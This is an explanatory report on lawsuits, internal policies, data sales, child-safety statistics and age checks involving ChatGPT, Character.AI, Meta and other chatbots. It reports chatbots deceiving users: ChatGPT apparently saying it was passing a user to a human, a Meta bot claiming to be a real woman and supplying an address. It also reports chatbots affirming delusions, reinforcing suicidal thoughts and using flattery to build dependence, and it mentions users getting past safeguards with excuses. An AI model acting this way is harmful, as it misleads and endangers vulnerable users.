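How much the bypass matters depends on which legal claim a jury is considering. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) summarised the claims in a related case over the death of Zane Shamblin. His parents say that ChatGPT told him it was handing him over to a human when it could do no such thing. Their product claims and the amended Raine complaint raise four main questions:

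| What the plaintiffs have to show | How much a bypass matters |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary user would expect | Quite a lot: someone who has dismissed many warnings may expect less protection |
| A safer design was feasible, such as ending conversations about self-harm | Less: the plaintiffs can say that a safer design would have withstood the excuse |
| OpenAI failed to warn about emotional dependence | Little: nobody can get around a warning that didn't exist |
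| OpenAI knew about the risk and disregarded it | Little: the answer depends mainly on the company's records |

A jury can also divide the blame, so the misuse defence might reduce what OpenAI pays without clearing the company. I think the effort needed to bypass the safeguards should count for a lot. A teenager who spends days defeating several layers of protection bears more responsibility than one who gets past them with a short excuse. The provider decides how much effort a bypass takes, and it can see from its logs how often people succeed.

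### Adults whose attachment ended badly

The clearest case of a romance with ChatGPT ending in a death is Alexander Taylor's, which The New York Times reported in June 2025. Taylor, who was 35, had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. He had been writing a novel with ChatGPT when he fell in love with Juliet, a persona he came to believe was conscious. He then became convinced that OpenAI had killed her, spoke of revenge, and died in a confrontation with police.

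Unlike nearly all the people in the interview studies, Taylor seems to have stopped recognizing that he was talking to software, so those studies are of little use for judging how a companion affects someone in his condition.

The second man who died, Thongbue Wongbandue, had no crisis of that kind. He was a 76-year-old from New Jersey who had trouble thinking clearly after a stroke. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a flirtatious Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" had assured him it was a real woman and given him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train to the city and died of his injuries. He had not bypassed any safeguards, and a rule against the chatbot claiming to be human might have prevented the trip.

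Other users became attached to a chatbot as a friend or ally. Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. He had called ChatGPT "Bobby" and treated it as a friend, according to The Wall Street Journal, and it had apparently agreed with his delusion that his mother was plotting against him. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause one of the resulting lawsuits, ruling that related state cases would not settle all its claims. The judge decided only which court may hear the case, not whether ChatGPT played a part in the deaths.

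More suits followed in 2026. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes the case of a disabled man with bipolar disorder who says the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) covers a suit by a mother who blames ChatGPT's design for her daughter's death. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more cases, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

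Many of the adults were already ill or impaired, which companies can point to as another possible cause. Plaintiffs can answer that a product with hundreds of millions of users will certainly reach people with bipolar disorder or dementia, so its maker should design for them. Both points are sound. An existing illness makes it harder to tell who or what caused a person to get worse, but it does not excuse anyone who contributed.

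Few of these cases involve a sexual relationship. They are better evidence about dependence, delusion and badly handled crises than about erotic roleplay, and a ban on erotica would probably have made little difference to most of them.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, four months after Florida did. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, but also of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent. A state that alleges deception can focus on what the company knew and what it told parents, without having to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they amount to roughly one investigation.

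### What a single case can prove

A well-documented case, like a test account, can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is. If the transcripts show that ChatGPT kept discussing suicide with a boy after repeatedly referring him to crisis services, then its safeguards can fail in that way.

An individual case cannot show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If they die by suicide at about the worldwide rate, roughly 9 in 100,000 a year, then about 81,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Many would have talked to it in their last weeks because they used it routinely.

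If ChatGPT raised or lowered the risk by 1%, about 810 more or fewer people would die each year. The real rate among users may differ because they are not representative of the world's population. Either way, lawyers could find dozens of terrible transcripts, while people whom a chatbot persuaded to phone a friend have no reason to sue.

Showing that the chatbot caused one particular death is a separate problem. A civil court asks whether something is more likely than not. Suppose that heavy use of a chatbot multiplied a person's risk of suicide by *R*. If we knew nothing else about a user who died, the chance that he would have lived without the chatbot would be about (*R* − 1) ÷ *R*:

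| How much the chatbot multiplies the risk | Chance that it made the difference |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |

This reasoning alone would favour the family only if the chatbot more than doubled the risk. Nobody has measured *R*, and it surely varies from person to person. Both sides therefore care a lot about the transcripts, which can change the probability substantially. Wongbandue set out for an address that the chatbot had supplied, so the link between its output and his trip is direct. If OpenAI is right that Adam Raine had been at risk for years, the link in his case is harder to trace.

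Claims about causation often become more definite as people repeat them. The OECD entry on the British teenager says that ChatGPT's failure "directly contributed to his death", but that summary is machine-generated, and the OECD warns that it does not represent the organization's official views. OpenAI overstates the opposite case when it claims that a full reading of Adam's chats shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. The chats can't show what he would have done with a different chatbot or without one.

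### What Meta's internal rules allowed

Internal documents can establish whether a company had forbidden or approved its chatbot's behavior, which a single death leaves unclear.

In August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. The document defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when training and reviewing the company's chatbots. The standards allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, but not to describe sexual acts to them in roleplay. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document. The standards also did not bar chatbots from telling users that they were real people, as Big sis Billie had told Wongbandue.

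Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. It is hard to accept that they weren't company policy if several departments had approved the document. According to the document, however, its standards described tolerable replies, not necessarily ideal ones.

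The rules help to explain why testers posing as minors had been able to draw Meta's chatbots into romantic exchanges earlier that year. A better filter could not have solved the whole problem, because a filter built to these standards would have allowed romantic exchanges. The rules don't show how many children had such conversations.

Internal Meta messages became public in January 2026 through a filing in New Mexico's lawsuit against the company. They included warnings from child-safety staff in early 2024 about romantic chatbots and minors. The state alleges that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected stricter limits. Much of the evidence about him comes from other employees describing what he wanted, which is weaker evidence than a message he wrote himself. Meta accused the state of selecting documents to support its case, and said the same records show that Zuckerberg wanted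 explicit chatbots kept away from younger users.

The warnings themselves are stronger evidence because staff wrote them before anyone had sued over the chatbots. Meta cannot easily claim that nobody had thought of the risk. Similar records from OpenAI could determine whether the claim of intentional misconduct in Raine succeeds.

### The Character.AI cases

The best-known case against a companion platform concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that year. According to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026), her complaint alleged that a manipulative, human-like chatbot drew her son into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts.

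Sewell's case differs from Raine because Character.AI offered ready-made romantic characters. He did not have to turn a homework tool into a partner or invent an excuse to get around safeguards. The company also told parents that the service was suitable from the age of 13. It therefore had little room to argue that he had misused it.

The company instead argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covers a chatbot's output. The judge rejected that argument at an early stage and let most of the claims proceed. Other families sued too. The company settled in 2026 for undisclosed sums, Harrison Dupré reports. Garcia's case, which came closest to testing these claims, formally ended in October without a verdict. A settlement may reflect guilt, legal costs or fear of a jury, and outsiders can't tell which.

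Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18 in 2025. The company called this step "more conservative than our peers" (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The change removed the product's main feature for minors, which is much stricter than the limits on romance in ChatGPT's teen mode.

The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed legal costs, difficulty making a profit and investors' worries about the lawsuits. He also told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company. The platform still had about 12 million monthly users, at least 2 million of them children.

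### Who gets the conversations?

Character.AI's bankruptcy raised a privacy risk, because the company could sell its chat records to pay its debts. Those records included what people had told its characters about their sex lives, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. In one test by two consumer groups, a character posing as a therapist had promised that "anything you share here stays just between you and me."

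According to the states, the sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The records also included IP addresses, possibly other location data, and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. A buyer could therefore learn which teenagers had seemed suicidal, and perhaps roughly where they lived.

Character.AI argued that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer user data, according to anoni.net's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, D.C., objected that the sale terms would let the buyer ignore deletion requests and use the conversations without restriction. In November the court had an independent privacy expert review the sale.

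The leading bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, named after a running joke about the characters' prose. It had been formed one day before Character.AI chose it. In *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026), Harrison Dupré reports that the judge made Character.AI reveal that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind the company.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth over $32 million, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Of that, $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The cash comes to less than $1.20 per account, and the sale also includes the brand, the apps and the AI models. Disney will pay $20 million for a separate licence to some of the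 technology, which does not include the chats.

Character.AI says the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. If the buyer and the court hold the company to this, it will prevent the worst of the harm that the states feared. States were still objecting after the auction, and the court has set a hearing for December 7 and 8. The promise also depends on the company knowing who is under 18. A 15-year-old who signed up with a false birth date would have an adult account, and her conversations would be sold with the rest. The announcement doesn't specify what happens to chats written by minors who have since turned 18.

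Deleting everything would also have a drawback for adults. The company says it is transferring the histories so that people can keep their accounts and characters, and the reaction to the loss of GPT-4o suggests that many would be distressed to lose them. It would be fairer for the company to ask each adult before the transfer and delete the chats of anyone who refused or did not answer.

General-purpose chatbots hold similar records. One suit filed in October 2026 is a proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data, and several of the state complaints make related claims. When a user moves a companion to another provider, the old provider may still have the original conversations.

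Deleting a chat also may not remove what a model has learned from it. Character.AI states in its own documents that it trains its models on users' conversations, and Smirks and Pangs is due to receive those models even if it receives no children's accounts. Jones argues that the court should find out how Character.AI built the models before anyone buys them. The US Federal Trade Commission went further in 2022, when it made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy both data from children under 13 and the models it had built with that data.

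## Chatbot roleplay that sexualises children: what platforms and investigators report

Some adults use chatbots for sexual roleplay about children. Because these users are adults, age checks and teen modes do little to stop them. Most of the large figures that platforms and investigators have published on this subject count related things, such as characters' stated ages, labels on chatbots, or reports about images, rather than the roleplay itself. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) usually means images and videos, and countries differ on whether the law also covers text.

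### Characters aged 13 to 17 on Character.AI

Between April and August 2025, when Character.AI still let teenagers chat freely, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues collected the text that users had written to define 5.76 million of its chatbots (*Caught in a Mafia Romance*, 2026). They then examined 1,468 of the most popular chatbots and a random sample of 1,000.

Sixty-three percent of the popular chatbots set up an intimate relationship with the user. These relationships ranged from a husband to a secret crush, so the figure includes many that were romantic but not sexual.

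The paper also states that 21% of the popular chatbots included at least one character aged 13 to 17. That sounds like one in five, but the percentage covers only the 344 chatbots whose descriptions gave an age. As a share of all the popular chatbots, it is about one in twenty:

| | Popular chatbots | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots examined | 1,468 | 1,000 |
| Gave a character's age | 344 | 157 |
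| Had a character aged 13 to 17, as reported | 21% of the 344 | 28% of the 157 |
| The same, as a number of chatbots | About 72 | About 44 |
| The same, as a share of all chatbots examined | 4.9% | 4.4% |

Another 4% of the popular chatbots that gave an age, or about 14, had a character under 13.

The 5% can't be read as the share of chatbots that sexualise children, because the paper's main tables list ages and relationships separately. Anywhere from none to all of the 72 could be intimate. The researchers put intimacy between an adult and a minor in a "taboo" group, along with incest, but those tables don't give a figure for that group. However, 77% of the popular chatbots gave no age, and 20% had a school or educational setting, so some of the characters without a stated age are probably teenagers too.

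The descriptions also don't show who was talking to these characters. Kieserman and colleagues take the young characters and school settings as signs of young users. A 15-year-old flirting with a 15-year-old character raises the concerns about minors covered earlier, but is very different from an adult seeking out a child character.

Character.AI's moderation had gaps. A chatbot whose description openly referred to sexual interest in children was still on the site several months after the researchers reported it.

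### Chatbots advertised as sexualised minors

Graphika, a company that investigates online networks, looked for chatbots that openly portrayed minors sexually. *Character Flaws* (López G., Siegel and McAweeney, 2025) describes these as one of three harmful types, along with chatbots promoting eating disorders or self-harm and chatbots expressing hateful or violent extremist views. CyberScoop reports that the investigation found at least 10,000 chatbots advertised as sexualised, minor-presenting characters.

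Some of them ran on the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which outside developers can connect to their own products. Users can therefore get this material from a general-purpose model without opening ChatGPT. OpenAI tells developers when it sees their users trying to generate abuse material, and bans developers who fail to deal with a persistent problem.

Graphika's figure of 10,000 is a count of chatbots, not conversations, so people may use them very little or a great deal. A few popular chatbots can account for most of the use. In the Character.AI study, the median chatbot in the random sample had 796 interactions, while the median in the popular sample had nearly 29 million. Graphika's figure also leaves out chatbots that behave this way without advertising it.

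The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse imagery online and gets it removed, first found such imagery linked to chatbots in 2025. According to IWF's *‘Disturbing’ AI-generated child sexual abuse images found on hidden chatbot website* (2025), analysts recorded 17 reports from one website between June 1 and August 7. About 16 of them mostly involved Category C imagery, the least severe British legal category, and about 14 mainly depicted children aged 11 to 13.

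The website also offered sexual roleplay about children, but the 17 reports concern its pictures. The charity's larger totals also concern imagery, so they provide almost no evidence about text. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, up 14% on the year before. In October 2026 the charity announced that it had found more AI-generated images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025.

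### What OpenAI detects, bans and reports

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) gives the most detailed account of such attempts on a general-purpose chatbot. The company describes four kinds:

- requests to generate abuse images
- uploads of abuse images with a request to describe them
- sexual roleplay that includes such uploads
- requests for stories that sexualise minors or show them being abused.

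OpenAI bans accounts for any of these. It reports people who attempt the roleplay or stories to the authorities "when apparent CSAM is involved", which suggests that someone who used only text might be banned but not reported. But in the same post, OpenAI promises to report anyone who tries to generate "child sexual exploitation material", a broader term that it doesn't define, so it is unclear whether it reports people when no image is involved.

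The reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit that runs the CyberTipline, the country's central system for reporting child sexual exploitation. OpenAI made 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 for the first half of 2026, an increase of 69%.

These are not numbers of offenders, because OpenAI may report the same person or image several times and sends extra reports in the most serious cases. The increase could come from more offending, more users or better detection. In both periods, there was an average of about one image or other item per report, so most reports probably concern files, though some could contain several items and others none.

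In November 2026, OpenAI released an image classifier that estimates whether a picture shows child sexual abuse. Vetted organisations can use it for free. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimates that it flags 48% fewer images than the previous tool while finding about as many abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 100 images and 20 were abusive, the new one would flag 52 to find the same 20, so reviewers would look at 32 innocent pictures instead of 80.

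Three companies tested the detection tool early. At one, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At another, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The third company found that the tool detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. These percentages measure different things, so the companies' results can't be compared directly.

ChatGPT also now interrupts attempts to find abuse material with a warning that explains the consequences and points to help. OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, although the user can still reach specialist support. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities. The company consulted child-protection groups and academics, including Joel Scanlan of the University of Tasmania, who had independently evaluated a trial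 of such warnings.

The OpenAI (2026) classifier examines images, so it can't detect text-only roleplay. For that, the company uses other software that considers context, and staff review what it flags. OpenAI published no error rates for text in these announcements, so outsiders can't judge how much the software misses or how often it flags innocent conversations. Testing is also harder than for most safeguards because, according to OpenAI, US law prohibits trying to make a model produce CSAM, even simulated CSAM.

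### Why the national totals reveal little about roleplay

NCMEC's totals for reports linked to generative AI look like an explosion: 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page shows how different the cases behind the last number are:

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Reports from Amazon's AI division, with no information police could act on | 1.1 million |
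| Using AI to alter or engage with an existing abuse file, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but not enough information to tell how it was used | 133,000 |
| Uploading a file and using text prompts to try to generate abuse material | 30,000 |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000 |

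Text roleplay would most likely be counted in the last row, which is about 0.2% of the total. But NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) describes that row as covering "chat-based grooming or abuse", so it might also include cases such as a man using AI to write messages to a real child. The 133,000 unclear reports could include many more chat cases. If only 3% of them involved chat, that would add about 4,000 reports and more than double the number in the last row.

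Journalists and politicians misread an earlier version of these numbers for months. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, traces the confusion to the "Generative AI" box on the reporting form, which companies tick for newly generated images, text-only requests and old images found in training data. Amazon supplied 380,000 of the 485,000 reports in the first half of 2025. Its reports came from checking training data against known abuse images. Amazon told Bloomberg that none involved AI-generated material and that its scans were set to produce many false alarms.

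Amazon and OpenAI together supplied about 94% of the reports in that period. A change in how either company looks for abuse could therefore greatly alter the national figure, even if offenders' behaviour stayed the same.

International Business Times UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) covers a study by Childlight, a child-safety research group. The percentage is consistent with a rise from 4,700 reports in 2023 to about 400,000 in 2025, which is roughly NCMEC's total without Amazon's reports. Childlight warns that limited data and gaps in the law obscure the scale of the problem.

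Some chatbot companies also sent incomplete reports. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* lists Character Technologies, which ran Character.AI, and X.AI, the company behind Grok, among firms that gave too little information in more than half of their reports to show where the offence happened. Without a location, NCMEC can't direct a report to a local police force. NCMEC noted a significant improvement from X.AI in early 2026.

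### How roleplay might endanger real children

The harm is clearest when the roleplay includes abuse images of real children, because someone abused a child to make the image and the user is circulating it again. OpenAI has found users uploading such material as part of a sexual roleplay, but it doesn't publish a separate count of these cases.

There is also good evidence that offenders use AI directly against children, mostly with images. NCMEC knows of more than 275 victims of AI-generated abuse imagery, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. It has also seen offenders make a sexual image of a child who refused to send one, then use it for blackmail. It lists AI-made fake accounts for contacting children as another risk, but gives no figure for them. Its 1.4 million reports of online enticement in 2025 cover all methods, and the number rose partly because a 2024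 law required companies to report such cases.

The evidence that roleplay normalises abuse is much weaker. The IWF's chief executive, Kerry Smith, said in 2025 that research shows viewing CSAM can normalise the sexual abuse of children, but the charity's announcement didn't name a study. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) goes further, saying such material increases the risk of contact offending (physical abuse). Both claims are about imagery. Text might have a weaker effect, or a stronger one because the user takes part, and the figures above don't show which.

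Finding that many offenders had used such chatbots wouldn't show that the roleplay leads people to abuse children. People already attracted to children are more likely to seek it out, just as lonely people are more likely to seek out a companion, and researchers can't ethically assign anyone to try it. The opposite theory, that fiction gives some people an outlet and so protects children, is hard to test for the same reasons.

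The concern about rehearsal, that an adult might use a chatbot to practise approaching or manipulating a child, has the least support. It is a reasonable worry because a chatbot replies and a story doesn't, but none of these counts separates practice with a chatbot from messages to real children. Even among ordinary adults, there is little evidence that practice with a companion changes how they treat people.

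I think the possible harm is serious enough for companies to refuse this roleplay without waiting for better evidence, but nobody should present the size of the risk as known.

### Fiction, free expression and the law

The main argument against punishing people for text is that no child takes part in making it. Novelists and survivors also write about abuse. OpenAI bans people for requesting stories that put minors in "sexually inappropriate and/or abusive situations", a rule that, read literally, would cover some serious novels. A survivor describing what happened to her may use many of the same words as an offender. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have jointly commissioned guidance on how AI systems should respond when someone discloses abuse.

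Kieserman and colleagues argue that moderation should protect users, especially minors, while leaving room for legitimate creative and sexual exploration. They warn that strict limits may drive people to less regulated sites. Kieserman compares Character.AI's chatbots to fan fiction in NYU Tandon's *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions*. These arguments concern romantic and sexual roleplay in general, and the researchers do not defend sexual content about children.

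Free expression is a stronger argument against imprisoning someone for what they write than against a company's refusal to help, because a novelist can still write the scene without ChatGPT. A mistaken report to the police could do far more harm than a refusal, which is a good reason to have a person review the conversation before the company reports it.

The US federal definition of child pornography covers visual material, not text. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual images made without real children, but the ruling did not protect pictures altered to show an identifiable child. Congress responded in 2003 with a law that also covers obscene drawings and cartoons.

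Sexual text about children can be illegal in the US if it is obscene. Under the usual test, text is obscene if it is sexual in a patently offensive way and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld most of the convictions of a man who ran a website of such stories. The Supreme Court has protected the private possession of obscene material at home since 1969, but that protection may not cover chatbot conversations, because they travel over the internet and are stored on a company's servers.

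A National Crime Agency official said British law covers "any material" that depicts child sexual abuse, whether or not the child is real, but the two statutes the IWF cites, from 1978 and 2009, are about images. Publishing obscene text is a separate offence in Britain. Canada's definition of child sexual abuse material includes writing, but its Supreme Court made an exception in 2001 for work that a person creates alone and keeps private. It is unclear whether someone who writes with a commercial chatbot is creating alone.

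## Age checks, teen modes and laws: what has been tried and how well it works

A company can block sexual roleplay about children for all users without knowing their ages. Romance and erotica are harder because a reply that is fine for a 30-year-old may harm a 13-year-old. The company has to work out which users are minors, and either it or a legislature has to decide what to allow them.

### The adult mode that never arrived

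OpenAI tried to loosen its rules for adults while tightening them for teenagers. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults, writing that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". The post surprised his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Hours earlier, the company had introduced a council of outside advisers on well-being.

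OpenAI first planned to launch the mode in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. All eight members of the council objected when OpenAI briefed them in January. They warned that users could become unhealthily dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to use the mode. One member, citing people who had died by suicide after growing attached to ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it would go ahead with the launch.

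OpenAI's planned adult mode would have written sexual text but produced no explicit images, audio or video, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

In early March OpenAI postponed the launch again, saying it had more important work, and later that month it shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, reports that some employees doubted that erotica fitted the company's mission, and that some investors thought the "relatively small upside" did not justify the risk to its reputation.

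OpenAI's engineers also found it harder than expected to get the models to write sexual content reliably. The company had trained them to avoid it, so lifting the rule against erotica was not enough. When the engineers used training data that included sexual material, the models also generated scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out.

Much of this comes from unnamed sources, so outsiders can't tell which objection mattered most. OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. That research would be useful because the existing trials of chatbot companionship didn't test erotic roleplay. In September 2026, A Crítica reported that the mode still had no launch date.

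### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

The adult mode depended on age prediction, which OpenAI began rolling out in January 2026 and now uses to place people in teen mode. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the main signals: how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active, how their use changes over time, and the age they gave. A later help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the person discusses.

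Any of these signals can mislead. A 16-year-old who writes software at night, for example, may look like an adult. Such detectors usually score each account, and the company treats users who score above a threshold it chooses as minors. OpenAI's descriptions include neither the threshold nor the error rates.

The software can mistake a minor for an adult, which leaves a child under the adult rules, or an adult for a minor, which puts the adult in teen mode. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints about the second error soon after the rollout.

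An adult in teen mode can appeal through Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes them within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. Once Persona confirms that someone is an adult, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account, so the software would not catch a minor whom Persona had wrongly passed.

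The age estimate can also change after months of use. If the software labeled Marta, our invented baker, as probably 17, Alder could become less affectionate overnight, and she would have to submit a selfie or an ID to restore its earlier manner. Some people took the loss of GPT-4o badly, so this kind of error can distress an adult as well as inconvenience her.

OpenAI says it defaults to the safer experience when it isn't confident about someone's age. This seems to conflict with the October 2026 test, in which accounts with adult birth dates stayed in the adult version for a week, even after their users wrote that they were 13.

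### What a 12% error rate means

The Journal reported that OpenAI's system had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, and that about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. At that rate, about 12 million minors a week would be under the adult rules. OpenAI told the newspaper that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

The 12 million figure is rough. OpenAI automatically gives teen protections to anyone who states an age under 18, so the 12% error rate may apply only to minors who gave an adult age. If half of the 100 million had given their true age, about 6 million would get through. The error rate may also have changed since.

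The 12 million would not all have had access to erotica, either. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* says the company planned age verification for the mode. If every user had faced an identity check, a minor misclassified as an adult would still have had to pass it. But The Next Web says OpenAI relied on age prediction rather than hard identity checks. If so, the 12% would matter much more.

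The Next Web also gives an error rate of about 10%, which it describes as the share of all users whom the system could misclassify, whereas the 12% figure is a share of minors. Ten percent of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users is 90 million people, and most of them would be adults.

OpenAI could catch more minors by lowering the threshold, but it would then misplace more adults. Suppose the scores of adults and minors form two bell curves of equal width, with centres three standard deviations apart. This separation is invented, and it would make for quite a good detector. If adults score 0 on average and everyone above a threshold *t* goes into teen mode, then:

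share of minors taken for adults = Φ(*t* − 3)

share of adults taken for minors = 1 − Φ(*t*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *x* standard deviations above its centre. With 100 million minors and 800 million adults, the choices look like this:

| Minors taken for adults | Adults taken for minors |
|---|---|
| 20%, or 20 million | 1.5%, or 12 million |
| 12%, or 12 million | 3.4%, or 27 million |
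| 5%, or 5 million | 8.8%, or 70 million |
| 1%, or 1 million | 25%, or 200 million |

Reducing the number of missed minors from 12 million to 1 million would put 200 million adults in teen mode, where they would outnumber the minors two to one. So many adults would be affected because there are eight times as many adults as minors. Reducing both errors at once would require a better detector.

Mistaking a minor for an adult does more harm than mistaking an adult for a minor. An adult wrongly placed in teen mode gets an email and can appeal, but a 14-year-old given the adult rules has no reason to complain. This is a good argument for a fairly strict threshold. The harm to a minor the system misses also depends on what the adult rules allow. By shelving its adult mode, OpenAI kept its ban on erotica in force for these minors without having to improve its age checks.

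### How teen mode is designed

ChatGPT for Teens, launched in August 2026, builds on OpenAI's rules for users under 18. Those rules are based on four commitments: to put safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, to encourage teenagers to seek help from people offline, to treat them as teenagers, and to be open about how the product should behave. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* lists situations that need extra care, including requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. The American Psychological Association commented on an early draft.

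The mode's limits on romance and claims to have feelings are meant to remove what makes a chatbot attractive as a companion. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told the Associated Press that her team had looked for cues that might lead a teenager to "develop a relationship to it" (Ortutay, 2026, *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens*). The mode also reminds teenagers to take breaks, identifies itself as AI, and warns them before they upload a private picture.

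Much of the rest concerns schoolwork. Study Mode replaces quick answers with guiding questions, and parents or teenagers can set hours when it is on by default. Parents can also turn off voice, image generation and memory. Turning off memory matters for companionship because the persona then has to start afresh in each conversation unless the user supplies the history.

A parent and teenager must both agree to link their accounts, so a teenager who wants privacy can refuse. OpenAI says the mode should be safe without parental controls. Linked parents receive notices about possible self-harm, and OpenAI has added notices about eating disorders since the launch. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) describes another notice, sent when the company closes a teenager's account over threats or acts of violence.

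In the October tests, the mode refused sexual roleplay but still often talked like a friend. OpenAI now publishes results from its own under-18 safety tests in the technical reports on its models. OpenAI's tests cover sexual content and self-harm, but its announcement doesn't list emotional dependence.

### How other companies treat minors

Other companies disagree about whether to admit minors. The entries for Meta and Grok describe their rules as of January 2026, and any of these rules can change with little notice.

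| Chatbot | Who may use it | Main limits for minors |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | From age 13 | Teen mode, with no romance or claims of feelings |
| Gemini | From 13 in most countries, or younger with a parent's permission | Stricter content rules; parents control access for younger children |
| Meta AI | From 13 | Teenagers keep the assistant but lose access to Meta's AI characters |
| Grok | The app asks for an age but doesn't verify it | Default chat, a voice mode for stories and trivia, and a companion for children |
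| Claude | Adults only | None, because Anthropic closes accounts it finds to belong to minors |

Meta first promised parents a switch to turn off private chats with its AI characters, then said in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready. The suspension applies to people who gave a teenager's birth date and to those Meta's software suspects are minors, so it relies on guessing users' ages, as ChatGPT's teen mode does.

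Anthropic's approach, admitting only adults, is the simplest in principle. It has no teen version to offer a minor who gives her age, so she has a strong reason not to give it. If Anthropic doesn't detect her, she gets the adult product, though Claude's rules forbid explicit sexual content for adults too.

### Does a general-purpose chatbot count as a companion?

Lawmakers usually write these rules for "companion" chatbots, a term that suggests Replika more than ChatGPT. Whether a law covers ChatGPT depends on how it defines a companion, for example by what the product can do or by what its maker intended.

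California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), was signed in October 2025 and applies to chatbots based on what they can do. It covers systems that give human-like replies, are "capable of meeting a user’s social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance.

ChatGPT very probably fits that definition, because thousands of people already use it to meet social needs and its memory helps it sustain a relationship. Before the governor signed the bill, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* that the bill might also cover virtual assistants and chatbots on ordinary websites.

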